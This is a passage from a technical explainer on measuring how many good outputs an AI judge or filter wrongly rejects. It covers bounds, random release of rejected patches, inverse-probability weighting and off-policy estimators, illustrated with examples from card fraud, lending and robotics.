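Chen and colleagues derive these limits for any number of decision-makers by treating the assignment of cases as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who gets accepted but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The decision-makers must differ in whom they accept, and the assignment must not depend on unrecorded facts about the case. The assignment must also satisfy an exclusion restriction, as the busy weeks in the previous section had to.

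Let g be the share of cases that a decision-maker accepts and that succeed, and b the share that the decision-maker accepts and that fail. In the simplest version of the result, the overall success rate is

at least the largest g, and at most 1 − the largest b.

The strict judge alone gives a range of 57% to 97%, and the lenient judge alone gives 68% to 88%. The combined range is also 68% to 88%, so adding the strict judge's outcomes to the lenient judge's doesn't narrow it. Chen and colleagues prove that every value in the combined range is consistent with such data.

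A company can often get narrower limits by calculating them separately for each kind of patch and then combining them. This is useful when the judges show a pattern like the one Stevenson found. For example, if one judge is lenient on interface changes and another on database changes, each can provide the outcomes that the other lacks.

An exact answer requires another assumption. Among cases with the same records, how much a case's chance of acceptance depends on the decision-maker must be unrelated to its chance of success. The success rate is then

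Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

calculated among cases with the same records, where Z identifies the decision-maker. With two judges, this is the marginal formula again. If the company applied it to all its patches at once, it would conclude that 55% of them would work, although it has already seen that at least 68% do. The formula treats marginal patches as typical of all patches, but if the judges have any skill, marginal patches are worse than average.

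The assumption holds if the records contain everything relevant to predicting the outcome. But if the company logs everything and its two judges are the same model with different fixed thresholds, the formula works only for scores between the thresholds, where the company could simply count the outcomes instead. At any other score, both judges make the same decision and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

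Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, randomly assigned one to each application, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers rejected. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden factor, which the researchers built from the part of repayment that the recorded information couldn't predict.

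Classifiers trained using the bounds outperformed those trained in the ordinary way on accepted cases by a wider margin as the hidden factor became more influential. They also beat classifiers trained with the exact formula, even when its assumption held, perhaps because a ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. The experiment supports using bounds when training a model. It is weaker evidence about real decision-makers, because the simulation guaranteed random assignment and officers who differed in strictness.

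*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the average risk in each racial group, including defendants whom judges had detained. If a judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would have shown the average directly. No judge did, so the paper extrapolates from judges who released defendants at high rates. It concludes that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of release decisions.

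The patch company could extrapolate in the same way. Precision falls from 95% for the strict judge, which accepts 60% of patches, to 85% for the lenient judge, which accepts 80%. Extending that straight line to full acceptance gives a precision of 75%, which would put the strict judge's recall at 76%. If the 20 patches in every 100 that both judges reject instead worked as often as the 20 that only the lenient judge accepts, 79 of every 100 would work and the strict judge's recall would be 72%. The choice of extrapolation matters less as the lenient judge gets closer to accepting everything.

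### Random assignment for AI judges

A company can assign AI judges more reliably than a court assigns human ones. It can randomly vary the threshold, the prompt or the model version, and it doesn't need to use the lenient setting often. Sending 1,000 of its 10,000 patches to the lenient judge would produce about 200 extra merges, of which about 90 would fail. That many failures may be tolerable for code that engineers can roll back, but much less so for replies that a harm filter flags as dangerous.

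Varying only the threshold is the simplest design, because a lower threshold accepts everything that a higher one does, apart from run-to-run noise. Different prompts or models may disagree in both directions, but the company can run both judges on every patch and see where they disagree, whereas a court can't rerun a human judge on someone else's cases. In the earlier example, where the strict judge accepted 10 working patches that the lenient one rejected, running both would show that at least 78 of every 100 patches work, rather than 68. The strict judge's recall would then be between 65% and 73%.

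Running two judges on the same patch doesn't produce an outcome. Suppose the strict judge decides which patches get merged, and the company only records the lenient judge's verdicts. If the judges disagree on 20 of every hundred patches, the company never merges those 20, so it can't tell which judge was right. It can find out only by sometimes merging patches that the lenient judge alone approved. If the lenient judge decides what gets merged, the company can test a stricter judge on the merged patches without giving it any authority.

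Each task, rather than each attempt, should be assigned to a judge. Otherwise, a coding agent that resubmits a rejected patch may eventually reach the lenient judge, whose accepted patches would then include some that the strict judge had rejected. The judges should also affect outcomes only through which patches they accept. If one judge writes better comments and the agent uses them to revise its code, the patches that judge accepts may succeed more often because the comments improved them. Similarly, engineers who know that the lenient judge accepted a patch may watch it more closely and report more failures.

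The company could also assign borderline rejections at random to engineers who differ in how readily they override the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used a related approach to study bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Engineers may do better, but the company shouldn't assume that their overrides correct the AI judge's mistakes.

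In best-of-several selection, every judge chooses one answer per prompt, so no judge is stricter or more lenient than another. Random assignment still shows which judge's choices turn out better on average, but not how far those choices fall short of the best available answers.

Many companies will instead have a log in which the threshold changed. Suppose the threshold was 70 in March and 55 in April, and the acceptance and success rates match those in the first table. The difference between the months again suggests that 11 of the 20 marginal patches worked. But if April's tasks were harder, the old threshold might have accepted 60 patches that month, with only 54 of them working. In that case, 14 of the 20 marginal patches worked, or 70%. The coding agent, the mix of tasks or the engineers' standards for rolling back a patch could have changed between the months, and the company may have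 lowered the threshold because of one of those changes.

Complete logs solve part of this problem. They give the company a sound success rate for April's marginal patches (those that scored from 55 to 69) and let it check whether patches scoring 70 or more worked as often in April as in March. But applying the marginal patches' rate to the patches rejected in March still requires assuming that the two months' patches were alike.

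## Releasing a random share of rejected outputs

The lenient judge in the previous section also rejected the worst-scoring patches, so the company saw no outcomes for them. To see how every kind of rejected patch would do, the company can use *random release*, where the pipeline merges each rejected patch anyway with a probability of 5%.

With 4,000 rejections, the company merges about 200 extra patches. If 60 of them work, then about 1,200 of the 4,000 would have worked, because each released patch represents 20 rejected ones. The judge's recall is then 5,700/6,900, or 83%. Allowing for sampling error, it is probably between 80% and 86%. From the original log alone, the company could only conclude that recall was between 58.8% and 100%.

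Multiplying by 20 is the simplest form of *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each outcome counts as one divided by the chance of observing it. If πᵢ is the probability of releasing patch i, the estimated number of false rejects is

F = Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the released patches. The estimate is right on average because a working patch adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected contribution is exactly 1. A failing patch always adds 0.

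This calculation needs no assumption about what information the judge used or how quickly success falls with the score. There is overlap because every rejected patch had a 5% chance of being merged. Outcomes are missing at random because the draw has nothing to do with the patch. But the company has to log every patch's release probability and follow every draw. If engineers quietly pull the released patches that look worst, the remaining ones no longer represent 20 rejections each.

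### How many releases are enough

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of releases. This table assumes that 30% of the released patches work:

| Patches released | Extra failures | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 77–89% |
| 200 | 140 | 80–86% |
| 800 | 560 | 81–84% |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many releases and causes four times as many failures. The 200 releases already add 140 failures to the 300 the company had before. A rough answer takes far fewer releases. In world A from earlier, a tenth of the rejected patches would work, and in world B three quarters would. Twenty releases would produce about 2 successes in world A and 15 in world B, enough to tell the two apart. A company that checks the result after every release needs a method that allows for repeated checks, such as a confidence sequence.

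Detecting rare events takes many more releases. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n (the *rule of three*). If none of the 200 released patches worked, up to 1.5% of the rejected patches, or 60, might still be good. Recall would then be at least 99%, so the company could stop worrying about false rejects.

The same arithmetic is much less reassuring when the rejected outputs could cause harm. The filter described earlier blocked 2,000 of 100,000 replies and let through 30 that users reported as harmful. Suppose the developer releases 100 of the blocked replies and none causes harm. Up to 3% of the blocked replies could be harmful, or 60 replies, twice as many as the filter let through. To show that fewer than one in a thousand is harmful, the developer would need about 3,000 harmless releases, more than the filter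 blocked in total.

Small categories have a similar problem. If the judge rejected 100 patches to the login system, a 5% release would include about five of them. Even if all five failed, up to 45% of the rejected login patches could be good. A company that suspects the judge is less reliable in one category should release a larger share of that category and adjust the weights in its overall estimate to match.

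### Payment companies that let suspected fraud through

Payment companies have used random release for years. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018), a talk about card fraud at the payments company Stripe, describes letting through 5% of the payments that would otherwise be blocked for having a risk score above 50, to see what happens.

The talk gives an example with invented figures. Of a million payments, the system would block 100,000 but lets a random 5,000 of them proceed. Of those 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 frauds and 20,000 false rejects among the 100,000. Of the 900,000 payments the system accepts, 890,000 are legitimate and 10,000 are fraudulent. It therefore catches about 89% of fraud, and its recall in the sense used for AI judges, the share of good payments it accepts,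 is about 98%.

Stripe had to decide what counted as one case, because a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent. Manapat recommends making one random decision for the whole payment session. The patch company should make one draw per task, as it should when assigning tasks to judges. With a separate 5% draw for each attempt, a coding agent would have a 64% chance of getting a rejected patch merged within 20 attempts. Someone trying to get a dangerous reply past a harm filter could exploit separate draws in the same way.

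Stripe's approach is common. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel company Booking.com, reports that online businesses commonly approve a fixed percentage of transactions as a control group. It also warns of the high cost of knowingly letting fraud through.

Releasing rejected outputs can also harm accepted ones. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* reports that when Microsoft sent banks more fraudulent payments, the banks became suspicious and declined more of its legitimate ones. When the fraud rate rose by one percentage point, the banks' acceptance rate fell by about 15 points.

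In Manapat's example, releasing 5,000 blocked payments raises the fraud rate among payments sent to banks from 1.1% to 1.5%. If Microsoft's relationship held there, the banks' acceptance rate would fall by more than six points, a far greater loss than the released frauds. The relationship may not apply to other companies, but the patch company could face something similar. Engineers who keep seeing bad patches may start to distrust the coding agent and roll back good patches too, in which case the releases would change the outcomes of the accepted patches.

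### Releasing more patches near the threshold

Stripe moved away from releasing a uniform 5% of rejected payments. Releasing a payment with a risk score of 100 costs money and reveals little because it is almost certainly fraudulent, whereas one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat recommends lowering the release probability as the score rises, for example from 30% at 55 to 20% at 65 and perhaps one in 10,000 at 100.

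To see what this does for the patch company, suppose 1,600 of the rejected patches score from 50 to 69 and 60% of them would work. The other 2,400 score below 50 and only 10% would work. The company can spread 200 releases evenly or concentrate them near the threshold:

| | Uniform | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Released, score 50–69 | 80 | 160 |
| Released, score below 50 | 120 | 40 |
| Expected failures | 140 | 100 |
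| Margin of error on success rate, 50–69 | ±11 points | ±8 points |
| Margin of error on success rate, below 50 | ±5 points | ±9 points |
| 95% range for recall | 80–85% | 80–86% |

The concentrated design causes 40 fewer failures and gives a better estimate for the patches that the company might accept if it lowered its threshold. It measures recall almost as well, but provides less information about the patches with the lowest scores, where the judge might be making a few serious mistakes.

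Concentrating releases too heavily in one score range leaves recall uncertain. If the company released only patches scoring 50 or more, it would estimate about 960 false rejects in that group but learn nothing about the 2,400 patches scoring below 50. Recall could then be anywhere from 63% to 86%, even before allowing for sampling error.

Very small release probabilities cause a different problem, because a single released output can change the estimate greatly. If the company released patches scoring below 50 with a probability of one in 1,000, it would usually release two or three. There is a 79% chance that none of the group's 240 good patches would be among them, and the estimate of false rejects for the group would then be zero. If at least one good patch were released, the estimate would be at least 1,000. Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model over a rolling 90-day window.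 A single payment with a weight of 10,000 could make the estimates jump when it entered or left the window.

Several lenders have released only borderline cases. In Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. The study's 787 applicants excluded anyone a loan officer considered egregiously uncreditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, reports that the extra loans were profitable, though much less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants. The lender had been turning away some profitable business, but the study doesn't show how many good borrowers the lender rejected overall. Because the officers were encouraged but not required to approve the selected applicants, they may also have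 passed over some of the weaker ones.

Similarly, Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Microcredit in the Philippines* describes a lender that randomised only among 1,601 applicants with middling credit scores. *The Impacts of Microcredit* (Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues, 2015) covers applicants whom a lender in Bosnia had marginally rejected. MicroCapital, a news service on small-scale lending, reports that none of the 1,198 people in that study had a poor credit history, had excessive debt or was suspected of fraud. These restrictions made sense because the researchers wanted to know how loans affect borrowers. A company that copied the design to validate a judge could decide whether to move its threshold slightly, but it couldn't calculate recall.

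### Overruling a robot's gate at random

*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses random release to check an automated gate on a robot's predictions. The robot uses a learned model to predict what lies beyond the range of its sensors. The gate estimates the chance that each prediction is right, largely from the record of similar predictions. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot must take another look or move more cautiously.

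In a simulated two-dimensional world, the researchers randomly overruled 20% or 50% of the gate's refusals, so that the robot acted on the original prediction. They also tested the gate in worlds where predictions had become less reliable in one area. These are the failure rates when they overruled 20% of refusals:

| Conditions | Threshold | Refused predictions | Allowed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
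| Normal | 0.6 | 31% | 21% |
| Normal | 0.7 | 34% | 19% |
| Degraded | 0.6 | 72% | 20% |
| Degraded | 0.7 | 53% | 19% |

The gate separates better predictions from worse ones, but under normal conditions, about two thirds of the predictions it refused would have been right. With the threshold at 0.6, the gate had given every refused prediction less than a 60% chance of success, but 69% of those the researchers released succeeded. Its estimates for these predictions were therefore too low, and the outcomes of allowed predictions could not have shown this error.

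A high success rate among refused outputs doesn't prove that the threshold is too strict. On the team's physical robot arm, a failed prediction lost about 21.7 seconds and another look took 4.0 seconds, so relying on a prediction saves time only if its chance of success is above 1 − 4.0/21.7, or 82%. Refusing predictions that succeed 69% of the time would then be correct. For patches, too, the right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does compared with the value of a working patch.

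Random release can also reveal a decline that doesn't show up in the allowed predictions. In the degraded worlds, at a threshold of 0.6, allowed predictions failed about as often as before (20% against 21%) because the gate refused most of the new failures. Weighting the released refusals by one over their release probability gave an overall failure rate of 31% to 33%, compared with 21% to 24% under normal conditions. A company that tracked only merged patches could miss a similar decline in its coding agent.

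The robot also got outcomes for some refused predictions without random release, because it later saw the places they were about. Under normal conditions, it got outcomes for 64% of refused predictions this way, and their failure rate was close to the rate measured by random release. In the degraded worlds, it got outcomes for only 4% to 5%. This incidental evidence may therefore become scarce just when a gate starts refusing many more predictions.

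Li and colleagues overruled refusals only in simulation. On the physical robot arm, a refusal led to a cautious probing touch instead. That touch doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had acted on the original prediction, so the accuracy of the gate's refusals on real hardware is unmeasured.

### Apple tasting

So far, the purpose of releasing patches has been to measure a fixed judge. A company may also want to improve its decisions as it learns, while making as few mistakes as possible. Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*. Someone sorting apples can learn whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and makes a mistake by tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Helmbold and colleagues and gives spam filters as an example, because users rarely check the emails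 that a filter hides.

The number of mistakes a judge makes while learning depends on which outputs are rare. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 outputs of many kinds, and only one kind is good. If it got feedback after every decision, it could reject everything until the first good output appeared, then accept that kind, making only one mistake. But if rejections produce no feedback, rejecting everything would never reveal which kind is good.

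Suppose the judge instead accepts each unfamiliar output with probability p. It accepts up to 10,000p bad outputs and rejects about 1/p good ones before accepting its first good one. The total number of mistakes is lowest when p is 1%, which gives about 100 mistakes of each type. With T outputs instead of 10,000, the best p is 1/√T and the total is about 2√T mistakes.

If every kind except one is good, the judge can accept everything and find the exception, again after one mistake. Missing feedback therefore does the most harm when good outputs are rare. Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the set under consideration is always right, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, the √T case doesn't occur. They also show that when outcomes are noisy, as they are for patches, the number of mistakes beyond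 those of the best rule still grows roughly like √T.

Apple tasting is closely related to *bandit* problems, in which a gambler must choose between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Tax and colleagues point out that the feedback differs. A gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, whereas a company deciding on a payment learns what both decisions would have led to if it approves the payment, and nothing if it blocks it.

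Two bandit methods have been suggested as cheaper alternatives to a control group. The first favors accepting transactions when the model's prediction is uncertain. The second, *Thompson sampling*, randomly draws a success rate from the model's current probability distribution and acts as if that rate were true, so it accepts promising cases more often. Either method may improve a company's decisions faster than releasing cases uniformly at random. But the first usually makes the same decision on identical cases, so it provides no release probability to use as a weight. Thompson sampling has a release probability that can be logged, although it may become too small to be useful.

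Insurers have the reverse problem, because they discover fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that always investigating the most suspicious claims can teach an insurer the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk. Simulations suggest that this works, but a comparison on real claims would need a randomly investigated sample. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies résumé-screening algorithms that deliberately select some unfamiliar candidates. It has the same gap, because its data include no interview results for applicants the firm didn't interview.

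### Starting lenient

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, works out how strict a decision-maker should be while still learning. In the simplest version, every case has the same unknown chance of success. An accepted case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, and a rejected case earns nothing. A decision-maker who knew the chance would accept whenever it exceeded c. One who doesn't know it should start with a threshold below c and raise it towards c as outcomes accumulate.

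Suppose c is 0.8 and the coding agent starts writing a new kind of patch, which works either 95% or 45% of the time. The company considers both rates equally likely, so it estimates that the next patch has a 70% chance of working. If it cared only about that patch, it would reject it. But merging ten of these patches has an expected loss of only 10 × (0.8 − 0.7), or 1 unit, and would usually show which rate is right. If the rate is 95%, merging the next 1,000 would gain an expected 150 units. The case for leniency weakens as evidence accumulates, because a kind of patch that has worked 7 times out of 10 could still have a true rate above 80%, but one that has worked 700 times out of 1,000 almost certainly doesn't.

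Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the derivation. After n outcomes, let p̂ be the estimated success rate and let γ, which is less than 1, be the discount applied to future earnings. The value of the best policy is

V(n, p̂) = max{p̂ − c + γ[p̂V₁ + (1 − p̂)V₀], 0},

where V₁ and V₀ are its values after one more success or one more failure. The first option is to accept, which earns p̂ − c on average and adds an outcome. The second is to reject, which earns nothing and adds no outcome. Since a rejection leaves the decision-maker's beliefs unchanged, the best decision about the next case is also to reject, and so on forever.

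So a policy that maximizes expected earnings can permanently reject a good kind of patch after some early bad luck, and then it stops collecting the evidence that would expose the mistake. Wei proves that the chance of acceptance should never fall to zero if the aim is instead to maximize average reward over an unlimited future. With AI judges, another reason to keep releasing a few patches is that the model assumes a constant success rate, but a new version of the coding agent may succeed where the old one failed.

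### Harm, consent and delay

Random release is easiest to justify when the company itself would suffer any damage and can undo it. An engineer can usually roll back a bad patch, but can't undo deleting a customer database or sending a message. Even a loan can harm the borrower. J-PAL reports that perceived stress rose among the South African borrowers, although symptoms of depression fell among the men.

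Those borrowers had at least applied for loans, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about drug doses hasn't agreed to receive an answer that the developer's own filter flagged as dangerous. The developer could limit releases to consenting adults, but their outcomes may not represent those of other users. It could also warn participants about the answer or have a clinician monitor the conversation. But warned users are less likely to act on a bad answer, so the results would understate the harm that the answer could do without a warning. Patches raise the same conflict on a smaller scale, because engineers who know that the judge rejected a patch may fix it before it fails.

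Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. Cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, so Manapat describes leaving a 60-day gap before using the data. If the patch company counts a released patch as working because nothing went wrong in the first week, it will overestimate the number of false rejects. Waiting longer gives a better measurement, but the company may have replaced the judge and coding agent by then. Conditions during the wait can also affect outcomes. J-PAL's *Increasing Access to Microcredit to Encourage Business Start-up and Participant Welfare* notes that the Bosnian experiment took place during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when many lenders saw late payments and defaults rise dramatically.

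Random release is less risky when the judge picks the best of several candidates, because the company can occasionally send a randomly chosen candidate instead of the top-ranked one. Comparing the outcomes shows how much better the judge's choices are than random ones, but not how close they come to a perfect judge's.

Some outputs should never be released, whatever the company might learn from them. It should write rules that exclude these outputs before it draws the random sample. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 rejected patches could delete customer data. The company releases 5% of the other 3,600, or 180 patches, and 54 of them work. At that rate, about 1,080 of the 3,600 were false rejects. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 excluded patches might also have worked, so the judge's recall is between 79% and 84%, before allowing for sampling error.

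## Evaluating a different judge from logged decisions

A company can also use a log with random releases to estimate how a different judge, or the same judge with a different threshold, would have done on the same outputs. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 10% chance of accepting a patch that scores 65. Off-policy evaluation uses outcomes collected under one policy to estimate the results of another, so the company doesn't have to try every candidate judge on live work.

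Suppose the patch company accepts every patch that scores 70 or more, releases a random 10% of those scoring from 50 to 69, and accepts nothing below 50. A new batch of patches produces this log:

| Score | Patches | Merged | Worked | Estimate if all were merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 940 |
| 60–69 | 400 | 40 | 30 | 300 |
| 50–59 | 300 | 30 | 15 | 150 |
| 40–49 | 250 | 0 | – | unknown |

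Each released patch represents ten, so 30 successes among the 40 released patches scoring in the sixties imply about 300 among all 400. With a threshold of 60, the company would merge 1,400 patches and about 1,240 would work, a precision of 89%. Allowing for sampling error, the number of working patches is probably between 1,190 and 1,290. The company still can't calculate recall, but it can tell that recall would be about 1.32 times as high with a threshold of 60 as with a strict threshold of 70.

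The company can't measure precision at a threshold of 40, because it never merged any of the 250 patches scoring in the forties. Anywhere from none to all of them might have worked. Of the 1,950 patches the threshold would accept, between 1,390 and 1,640 would succeed, a precision of 71% to 84%, before allowing for sampling error.

The same log can test a judge built on a different model. The company runs the new judge on every logged patch, including the rejected ones. Suppose it accepts 1,200 patches:

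- 900 of them scored 70 or more under the old judge, and 860 of those worked.
- 260 scored from 50 to 69. The company had released 26 of these and 21 worked, which implies about 210 successes.
- 40 scored below 50 and have no outcomes.

The new judge's precision is then between 89% and 93%, again before sampling error.

These calculations assume that the patches would have been the same whichever judge was in place. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) makes the equivalent assumption that earlier decisions don't affect which cases arrive later. A coding agent that revises each patch until it passes would violate this assumption. If the threshold were 60, the agent might submit a patch that scores 61, whereas now it would keep improving that patch until it reached 70.

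### Three estimators

Let πᵢ be the probability that the old judge accepts output i, counting random releases as acceptances, and let νᵢ be the probability that the new judge accepts it. Dᵢ is 1 if the company used the output, and Yᵢ is 1 if it worked. The *inverse-propensity* estimate of the new judge's successes is

Σ Dᵢ(νᵢ/πᵢ)Yᵢ.

This is the same weighting as for random release, with νᵢ added for the new judge. It requires correct acceptance probabilities and overlap (πᵢ is above zero wherever νᵢ is), but it doesn't require a model of what makes a patch work.

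The *direct method* does need one. The company fits a model to the outcomes it has, then uses the model's predicted chance of success, q̂ᵢ, for every output:

Σ νᵢq̂ᵢ.

This method ignores the acceptance probabilities but relies on accurate predictions for the outputs that the new judge would accept. Dudík and colleagues note that analysts usually fit the prediction model without considering the new policy, so it may be most accurate for outputs that matter little to the evaluation. For example, the patch company has 1,000 outcomes for scores of 70 or more, where lowering the threshold changes no decisions, but only 70 outcomes for lower scores.

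The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the logged outcomes to correct it:

Σ [νᵢq̂ᵢ + Dᵢ(νᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − q̂ᵢ)].

If there is overlap, the result is right on average when either the acceptance probabilities or the predictions are right. The company should fit the prediction model on a separate part of the log, because the model's errors will look too small on outcomes used to fit it.

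The next table applies each method to the 400 patches scoring in the sixties, using a model that predicts a 65% success rate when the true rate is 75%. The last column shows the results if the 10% draw releases 50 patches by chance instead of 40.

| Estimator | 40 released, 30 worked | 50 released, 37 worked |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | 300 | 370 |
| Self-normalised | 300 | 296 |
| Direct method | 260 | 260 |
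| Doubly robust | 300 | 305 |

The inverse-propensity estimate rises to 370 because it multiplies the successes by ten regardless of how many patches the draw releases. The self-normalised version avoids this by dividing by the total weight of the released patches, which is the same as applying their 74% success rate to all 400 patches. The doubly robust estimate stays close to 300 because it multiplies only the model's errors by ten.

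A doubly robust estimate can also stay accurate when the logged release probability is wrong. If the company mistakenly recorded that probability as 20%, the inverse-propensity estimate from 40 releases would fall to 150, but a doubly robust estimate with an accurate model would still be 300.

Dudík and colleagues found that doubly robust estimates consistently improved on the other two methods in their experiments. In Kozodoi and colleagues' lending data, however, doubly robust estimates were less accurate than estimates that ignored rejected applicants.

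Coston and colleagues trained credit models on 7,414 loan applications, 45% of which the bank had funded, using predictions as in the direct method. Models trained with predicted outcomes for every applicant ranked the whole pool better than models trained only on funded applicants. But the researchers had simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults from recorded information, so outcomes were missing at random by design. A company with incomplete logs can't assume it would do as well.

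### Large weights and the effective sample

The *effective sample size* is a rough measure of how much a few heavily weighted outcomes dominate an estimate. It gives the number of equally weighted outcomes that would be about as informative:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight νᵢ/πᵢ of each outcome. For a threshold of 60, the 1,000 patches scoring 70 or more have a weight of 1 and the released ones have a weight of 10. The effective sample is 1,400²/5,000, or 392, although the company has 1,040 outcomes. It depends heavily on the release probability:

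| Release probability | Outcomes | Weight of each release | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 2 | 1,089 |
| 10% | 1,040 | 10 | 392 |
| 1% | 1,004 | 100 | 48 |

Analysts often cap large weights to make estimates steadier, but capping biases them. With a cap of 5, the 30 successes in the sixties would count as 150 instead of 300.

An estimate can be biased even when the effective sample is large. If the company gave every outcome a weight of 1, its effective sample would be the full 1,040. But its estimate of precision at a threshold of 60 would be 93% instead of 89%, because the 40 released patches would no longer represent the other 360.

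### Why doubly robust estimates still need overlap

With a threshold of 40, the doubly robust method has only the model's predictions to rely on for patches scoring in the forties. The old judge never accepted these patches, so Dᵢ is zero for all of them and the correction term disappears. The method normally needs only one of its two ingredients to be right, but knowing the old judge's acceptance probability exactly doesn't help the company here because that probability is zero.

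Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives the exact bias. Without overlap, the inverse-propensity estimate omits whatever the unsupported cases would have contributed, and the doubly robust estimate contains the model's full error on those cases. Suppose the model predicts that 140 of the 250 patches in the forties would work:

| Error in the estimated number of successes | 50 would work | 120 would work |
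|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | −50 | −120 |
| Doubly robust | +90 | +20 |

The log is the same in both columns, so you can't tell from it which method is closer to the truth. If the model happens to be right, the doubly robust and direct estimates are both right.

Counting unsupported cases as zero is particularly dangerous for a harm filter. If a developer uses inverse-propensity weighting to estimate how much harm a looser filter would cause, any reply that the old filter always blocked adds no harm to the estimate. The looser filter could therefore let through many dangerous replies without raising the estimate. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such gaps can also produce badly wrong results when a system learns a new policy from the log.

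A judge with a fixed threshold and no random release is the extreme case. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for rankings "fail drastically" when the logged system never varies its choices. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses similar cases that received different decisions. With a fixed threshold, such cases exist only right at the cut-off.

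Tamano proposes looking for overlap in earlier information about the same case. For example, some patches whose first drafts scored 45 may have improved enough for the company to merge them. Those patches can stand in for the rest if the prediction model makes the same error on both groups. That is a strong assumption here, because the two groups differ in their final scores, and the company wants to know how success depends on that score.

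### Where acceptance probabilities come from

Deliberate randomisation is the best source of release probabilities, because the company sets them and can record them with each decision. If it didn't record them, it has to reconstruct them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health chatbot by fitting a model of how the system chose its tools and conversational styles. The fitted probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average for tools and 5 points for styles. Such an error matters most when the true probability is small. If the company estimates a 10% release probability as 26%, it gives each outcome a weight of about 4 instead of 10.

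An AI judge's run-to-run variation is another possible source, though mostly for close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt, at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time. Ten identical verdicts don't rule out variation, since a judge that gave the other verdict a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of producing them.

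A judge's verdicts vary more at a higher temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small judges changed their verdicts. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, the rate rose from 3% to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 8% to about 14% for GPT-4.1-mini. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for random release, though, because a noisier judge also rejects good patches that it would otherwise accept.

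To use the judge's existing noise, a company needs to estimate each accepted output's probability of acceptance by rerunning the judge. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) explains why a fixed number of reruns gives biased weights. Suppose the judge accepts a patch 10% of the time, so the correct weight is 10. Twenty reruns might produce three acceptances, for a weight of 6.7, or one, for a weight of 20. The overestimates are larger than the underestimates, so the average is too high.

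They rerun the judge until the original result has occurred a set number of times, say five, then divide the number of runs by five to get the weight. If the fifth acceptance comes on run 50, the weight is 10. This estimate is exactly right on average.

The reruns must use the same model version, prompt and temperature as the original decision. Athey and colleagues suggest a check that a patch company could adapt. The judge should originally have accepted about 30% of the patches that it accepts in 30% of reruns. They also recommend leaving out cases where one result is almost certain, because the weights become too large or take too much computation to estimate. For a gate, that would exclude most of the patches that the judge almost always rejects and limit the evaluation to close calls.

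### Forwarding one of two replies at random

Athey and colleagues also propose comparing two language models by choosing at random between their replies. Both models answer the user's prompt, the system sends one answer at random, and the user rates it. Users don't have to read and compare two long answers. The system also logs the unsent answer, which shows what else that user might have received.

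The analysis compares answers by some feature, such as friendliness, using only pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. Chance decided which answer each user saw, so users who saw the answer with the feature should otherwise resemble those who saw the one without it. The difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates the effect of sending answers with that feature.

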